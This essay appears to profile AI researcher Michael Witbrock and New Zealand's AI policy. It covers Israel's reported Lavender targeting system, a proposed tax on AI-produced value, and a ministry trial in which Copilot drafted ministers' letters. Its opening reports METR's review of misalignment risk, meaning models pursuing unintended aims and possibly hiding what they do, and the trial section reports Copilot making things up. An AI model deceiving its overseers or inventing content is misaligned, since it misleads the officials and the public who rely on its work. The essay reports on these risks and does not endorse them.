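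The baseline is even less useful for judging whether people might lose control of an AI system, because nobody can count past cases and compare them with a human rate. The absence of catastrophes so far is also little evidence of how a more capable system would behave. In October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which its models pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that its methods would detect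 a higher risk.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes, as Witbrock does, for machines far more capable than people. If limited ability keeps the risk low, the risk grows with the progress that is supposed to cure diseases. His argument still works for an AI that reads mammograms, because doctors can count its mistakes and stop using it. Developers would need a different kind of evidence for an agent that acts on its own and might hide what it is doing, and METR judged that Anthropic's report fell well short of providing it.

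In Warkworth, Witbrock accepted that people needed some caution and rigour, at least until AI systems could do effective moral reasoning, which he said researchers were working on. Such reasoning would help with some failures, such as an assistant that follows an instruction without noticing whom it will hurt. But a person can reason well about ethics and still cheat, and an AI system that answers moral questions well might likewise act on other aims. People would therefore still need to be cautious even if AI systems were good at moral reasoning.

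### War

When people in the Warkworth audience raised the use of AI in war and elections, Witbrock was reluctant to put much of the blame on AI. He conceded that it could produce very convincing material, but said Donald Trump had become popular without it. He saw no evidence "whatsoever" that AI had made wars more dangerous. He called killer robots a serious question, but doubted that they made much difference in a world that nuclear weapons had already made too dangerous.

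The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak, because no country has used one in war since 1945, while an army can use targeting software every day. Within a year there were also claims that Israel had used an AI-powered database called Lavender to help identify human targets. Poland mentions them in the same article in which Witbrock talks about serving humanity.

Those claims came from Yuval Abraham's report in +972 Magazine in April 2024. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, despite knowing that the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

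If the officers are right, the software mistakenly exposed up to 3,700 people to attack. Human analysts might have had the same error rate, but they could not have produced so many names so quickly. An army that finds ten times as many targets at the same error rate makes ten times as many mistakes, so comparing error rates alone would miss most of the harm. This does not show that AI causes wars, and Witbrock was speaking before the report appeared. But it is no longer reasonable to say there is "no evidence whatsoever" that AI makes wars more dangerous.

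### A tax on what AI adds

In 2024 Witbrock also said more about how people would live if AI took their jobs. He told Watson that clerical work would probably go first and physical work later. He said society had a responsibility to replace jobs as the way people support themselves, and that anyone at risk should "start advocating". He suggested to the University of Auckland that the government could gradually increase income support or tax what AI systems produce. He reasoned that since New Zealand takes up to 39% of what a person earns, it could take "39 or 40%" of the increased value from an AI system that does the work instead. He said AI should be much cheaper than a person but needn't be free, and added that he was not an economist.

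Suppose a firm pays a clerk NZ$80,000 a year and replaces the clerk with an AI service that costs $20,000. The added value is the $60,000 saved. A 40% tax takes $24,000 and leaves the firm $36,000 better off, so it still has a good reason to use the AI.

The clerk used to pay about $16,300 in income tax, so the government comes out $7,700 ahead, but that gain is small compared with the $63,700 the clerk used to take home. The tax is also a smaller change than it sounds, because New Zealand's existing 28% company tax would already collect $16,800 if the firm kept the whole saving as profit. Witbrock's proposal amounts to raising the rate on this kind of profit from 28% to 40%.

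The saving would be hard to measure. When a clerk leaves, the old salary is in that year's accounts, but a new company that has never employed a clerk has no salary to compare with, and would have an incentive to claim that it would have managed without one. If competition makes firms pass the saving on to their customers, there may be no extra profit to tax. The tax office would also have to decide how much of a firm's gain came from AI and how much from better management or an ordinary spreadsheet.

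Foreign suppliers are a bigger problem for a small country that buys most of its AI from American companies. Suppose the supplier realises what its service is worth and charges $70,000 instead of $20,000. The firm now saves only $10,000 and pays $4,000 in tax. The extra $50,000 goes abroad, and the New Zealand government is $12,300 worse off than when it taxed the clerk, even before it pays anyone support. Competition between suppliers would help keep the price down, but the government cannot count on it.

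Taxing spending avoids some of these difficulties, because the tax office doesn't need to know whether a person or a machine did the work. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that consumption taxes could become a main source of revenue if AI displaces human labour. New Zealand already has one, a 15% tax on goods and services. But it would miss profits that foreign owners spend in their own countries, and it takes money from people who have just lost their wages. It would be fair only alongside the increased income support that Witbrock suggested, which is the expensive part.

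## New Zealand, organisations and government use of AI, 2025 to 2026

Witbrock's hopes for medicine and for sharing the gains from AI depend on hospitals, companies and governments using it well. The institute he founded at Auckland studies such organisations, as well as people and machines.

### Anything that can think

The NAOInstitute "covers anything that can think", according to the University of Auckland's *NAOInstitute*. Its members come from fields including biology, business and machine learning. They study how and why individuals, organisations and machines think, and how the answers could improve the world's wellbeing. Organisational intelligence is the ability of a group, such as a firm or a government, to know things, reason and act as a whole.

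Witbrock may treat the three together because, as he points out, speech is slow, so a hospital's staff can pool what they know only as fast as they can talk. A better machine also may not improve the hospital. If AI halves the time it takes to read scans but the hospital has too few surgeons, patients wait as long as before for their operations.

Fuchs, Witbrock and colleagues worked on a concrete example, the checking of building plans, in *Using Large Language Models for the Interpretation of Building Regulations* (2024). Officials have to check these plans against regulations written in ordinary language. Many architects now produce building information models, which are digital designs that include a label and measurements for each object. A program could check such a design automatically if it had the rules in a form it could apply. For example, a rule might require a handrail on any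 stair with more than two steps. In computable form, this becomes a condition (more than two steps) and an obligation (a handrail), and the program looks for stairs that meet the condition but have no handrail.

The researchers tested how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could translate regulations into LegalRuleML, a standard format for legal rules, after seeing a few examples. Like Cyc, the project relies on formal rules, but a language model writes them. An expert would still have to check each rule, because a mistake would lead to errors for every building the rule applied to, but would only have to check it once.

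According to NAOInstitute's *Our Team*, Stefan Fuchs's doctoral project was about helping regulators draft rules that machines can interpret from the start. This might also improve the rules, since an official who tries to formalise "adequate lighting" has to decide how much light is adequate.

The institute has shown little other work of this kind. NAOInstitute's *Our Research* features a paper on explaining medical AI and another on endangered languages, so work on organisations may be the least developed of the programme's three parts.

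### Why New Zealand?

In 2024, Witbrock told the University of Auckland to expect change from AI over the next five to ten years. People in countries that work out how to integrate AI will probably "benefit most and most rapidly", he said at a staff forum, according to the University of Auckland's *University AI expert Witbrock tapped by government for advice* (2025).

Witbrock argues that New Zealand needs AI more than larger countries do, because it may have one expert or none in a field where a large country has 100. AI could supply the missing expertise. He also thinks the country is a good place to work out how AI can serve everyone, because it is small and well resourced, with a welfare system and a record of social reform. (In 1893 it became the first self-governing country to give women the vote.) By 2025 he considered New Zealand "very well placed to benefit from AI".

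The arithmetic about experts is sound. If a specialty has one expert for every 5 million people, the United States will have nearly 70 and New Zealand will have about one, or by chance none about a third of the time. But a country without an expert also has nobody who can easily tell when the AI is wrong. A rural doctor with no specialist to call may still be better off with AI advice than with none, but someone abroad would have to check how good the advice is.

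It is less clear that being small makes a country good at adopting AI. A small government has fewer people to coordinate, but New Zealand's has not coordinated its technology well. Wray's *New Zealand government needs a digital 'reset', rapid review finds* describes a review for the public service commissioner, which found that the system for digital delivery across government was not working effectively.

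### Heavy use and little trust

*Could NZ's next Christchurch Call be a push for fairer, safer AI?* (Lensen, Plaut and colleagues, 2026) cites an InternetNZ report that found nearly eight in ten New Zealanders had used AI tools in the past year and more than half used them at least weekly. Unease was also rising. In *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (Tribe, 2026), Andrew Lensen, who teaches AI at Victoria University of Wellington, said New Zealanders were among the world's heaviest users of models like Claude and also among the most distrustful of AI. He considers the distrust healthy.

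Lagonsin (2026), in *Tuanz urges trust rules for New Zealand generative AI*, reports that TUANZ, an association of technology users, argues that public confidence will decide whether AI adds as much as $76 billion to the economy by 2038. That isn't obvious, because people evidently use AI they don't trust. But trust probably matters more when the government is the user, because someone whose benefit claim an AI system has rejected can't check its answer or stop using it, as they could with a chatbot they distrusted.

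New Zealand also does not control the AI it relies on. In *Building localised LLMs for NZ*, Knott notes that all the country's language-model services come from overseas, nearly all of them from the United States, and asks what would happen if the economy came to depend on them. A supplier could raise its prices, or a foreign government could restrict access. Either would do more harm if New Zealand had followed Witbrock's advice to integrate AI thoroughly. This is a good reason to have a second supplier and to keep some staff who can do the work themselves, though not a reason to go without AI, since countries depend on imported oil and medicines too.

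### The advisory panel

In June 2025 the Government Chief Digital Officer (GCDO), who leads the adoption of AI in the public service, made Witbrock chair of a new AI Expert Advisory Panel. The Department of Internal Affairs' *Government Chief Digital Officer appoints AI Expert Advisory Panel* (2025) lists five other members: Frith Tweedie of Simply Privacy, Paul Littlefair of Kiwibank, Te Taka Keegan of the University of Waikato, David Shanks of Inland Revenue and David Downs of New Zealand Story. Andrew Jackson, of the Policy Hub at Victoria University of Wellington, is an observer.

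Members serve for up to two years, so the first terms end by mid-2027. The Government Chief Digital Officer (GCDO) sets the panel's direction and may ask it to analyse a technical topic or review an agency's work, but the panel can only advise. According to the GCDO's *GCDO appoints AI panel to guide responsible AI use in public service*, the adoption of AI will reflect the positions of the government and the GCDO, "and not those of the individual panel members". It would therefore be a mistake to attribute the government's AI policy or its results to Witbrock.

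The panel has many uses of AI to advise on, as 70 public organisations reported 272 in one survey by the Government Chief Digital Officer (GCDO). Victoria University of Wellington's *Artificial Intelligence* lists the panel's duties as advising the GCDO, helping with communication and making connections with the wider AI community. The Policy Hub is the panel's secretariat. But neither the GCDO nor the Policy Hub appears to have published any advice, minutes or results from the panel by early December 2026.

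Other panels publish records of their meetings. OPMCSA's *AI* (2023) gives the minutes of an earlier panel that Witbrock sat on, convened by the prime minister's chief science adviser and the health ministry. In Britain, the Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026) gives meeting summaries for a comparable body. Witbrock's later panel may have given excellent advice in private, but the public can't tell whether it has changed anything.

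### Writing the minister's letters

The Policy Hub also worked on a trial at the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), separately from the panel. In March 2026 seven people used Microsoft's Copilot to draft ministers' replies to letters from the public, and staff then checked the drafts. Pennington (2026), in *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended*, describes the results, based on documents that MBIE took more than 100 working days to release.

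The assessors found significant gains in efficiency, but also that Copilot made things up, got the tone wrong and included material outside the minister's portfolio. Most staff accepted the first draft or changed it only slightly. The assessors thought this increased the risk that errors would get through, although most of the drafts may have been good. They relied on human review to contain that risk, but review offers little protection if the reviewers change very little.

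Judging AI against the human baseline, as Witbrock does, also requires counting the mistakes in letters that staff write unaided. Pennington mentions no such count, and even with one, seven users would be too few for a conclusive comparison.

The recommendations cast some doubt on the idea that AI can supply missing expertise. The assessors wanted new staff to work without AI for their first six months so that they learned the job. More experienced staff could then use it on harder letters, but for the hardest they would have to consult a subject expert first. In this office, at least, AI seemed safer as an aid to people who already knew the subject than as a substitute for them.

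The assessors nevertheless recommended extending AI to "all common processes" within 12 to 24 months, and looking at whether it could draft briefings and Cabinet papers. In the same month MBIE dropped the AI policy it had been writing, without telling the staff it had consulted. Staff and their union had made almost 90 submissions, raising concerns that included risk assessment, training and Māori data sovereignty (the principle that Māori should have authority over data about them). MBIE said it wanted to "normalise" AI and manage it through its existing oversight of technology. But checks designed for ordinary office software may not catch errors that such software doesn't make, such as inventing a policy in a minister's name.

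In May 2026 the government announced that it would cut 8,700 public sector jobs, and officials urged a much more aggressive use of AI to make this possible, according to IT Brief's *How to cut public sector jobs?* (2026). The core workforce was about 64,500, so the cuts equal roughly one job in seven. The Public Service Association, a union, objected that a chatbot could not replace thousands of experienced staff. The union has an interest in saying so, but the trial supports its objection, since experienced staff are most likely to notice a bad draft. The cuts also make Witbrock's question about income more urgent. If the savings all go to the budget, taxpayers will benefit from AI at the expense of the staff who lost their jobs.

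### Adoption and regulation

The government published its national strategy, MBIE's *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, in July 2025. In the foreword, the minister calls embracing AI "essential" for competitiveness and productivity. In *New AI strategy is long on 'economic opportunity'*, Lensen (2025) criticised the strategy for promising businesses a "light touch" while doing little about ethical and social risks.

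On 1 September more than 20 experts published an open letter to the prime minister, Christopher Luxon, and the opposition leader, Chris Hipkins, according to IDM's *NZ Experts Demand Urgent AI Regulation*. They asked for regulation supported by both main parties and a national body to oversee AI. The Spinoff's *You can trace NZ's lack of AI regulation* (2026) reports that more than 800 people, including the Green Party's co-leaders, had signed by the following February.

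The letter calls for rules that get stricter as the risk rises. Co-author Chris McGavin explained in the Science Media Centre's *AI experts call for more regulation* that a spell checker would face few requirements compared with facial recognition. Cassandra Mudgway, a law lecturer and co-author, described a gap in current law: the offence of making an intimate recording requires the victim to be in a place where they can reasonably expect privacy, but a deepfake shows an event that never happened anywhere.

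Witbrock puts more weight on AI's benefits, though he hasn't dismissed the critics. In 2024 he told the University of Auckland that people who list AI's risks "are not wrong to do so", but that it would be wrong not to weigh those risks against its "enormous potential benefits". When approval of a useful medical system is delayed, patients go without it. Joshua Yuvaraj, who signed the letter, acknowledged that strict rules may also drive companies to more permissive countries.

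But regulation can also help adoption. Olivia Erdelyi, another signatory, said that legal uncertainty was already keeping New Zealand's use of AI below the optimal level. This is more plausible for banks and hospitals, whose lawyers have to approve new systems, than for the individuals who already use AI every week. Other rules, such as a ban on sexual deepfakes, would hardly affect adoption.

It is unclear whether Witbrock signed the letter. He is not among the signatories the Science Media Centre quoted, but it quoted only some of them.

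### Slowing down, and an AI office

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for tools that could slow automated AI development, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By September, the heads of AI companies were calling for international cooperation to slow down.

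Lensen told the Science Media Centre that he would love to see a global agreement but found it hard to imagine. Countries had missed the Paris Agreement's goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C, he said, and they had saved the ozone layer only because there was a clear alternative to the harmful chemicals and switching cost much less. Mitchell (2026) reports in *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow* that Mudgway was a little more hopeful, pointing out that rival states had agreed to limit nuclear technology. Mudgway worried more that arguments about future models would distract people from harms that AI was already causing.

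Lensen also said New Zealand cannot compete to build such large models, so it has little development of its own to slow. He and several others wanted a national AI office or institute instead. In 2025, Alistair Knott, an AI professor at Victoria University of Wellington who had served with Witbrock on the health panel, had already given two reasons to create one. Countries increasingly discuss AI safety through their national institutes, so New Zealand misses some of those discussions, and Parliament keeps passing laws that affect AI without anyone coordinating them. Knott would leave model development to international coalitions and have New Zealand regulate how people use AI domestically, which is more realistic for a country of 5 million.

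Australia announced an Office of AI in July 2026. In the Science Media Centre's *Should NZ copy Australia's 'Office of AI'?*, Knott argued that New Zealand could readily set up its own from a central digital agency and a centre of AI expertise that the government was already creating. Knott disclosed that he belonged to a group applying for government AI funding, and Lensen disclosed that he co-directed an AI consultancy. David Tuffley, an Australian lecturer who supported his country's new office, warned that late or heavy regulation would only ensure that others built the technology under their own rules. The Spinoff's *If AI is about to upend everything, where's all the AI policy?* reported that the National Party, which led New Zealand's government, said it had tried to reduce barriers to adoption while promoting responsible use.

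Witbrock does not appear to have taken a public position on slowing AI or on a national office. His last known statements on AI policy date from 2025, when he said that superhuman minds seemed to be on the way. Someone who expects that could want New Zealand to hurry so it benefits early, or the whole world to slow down and prepare.
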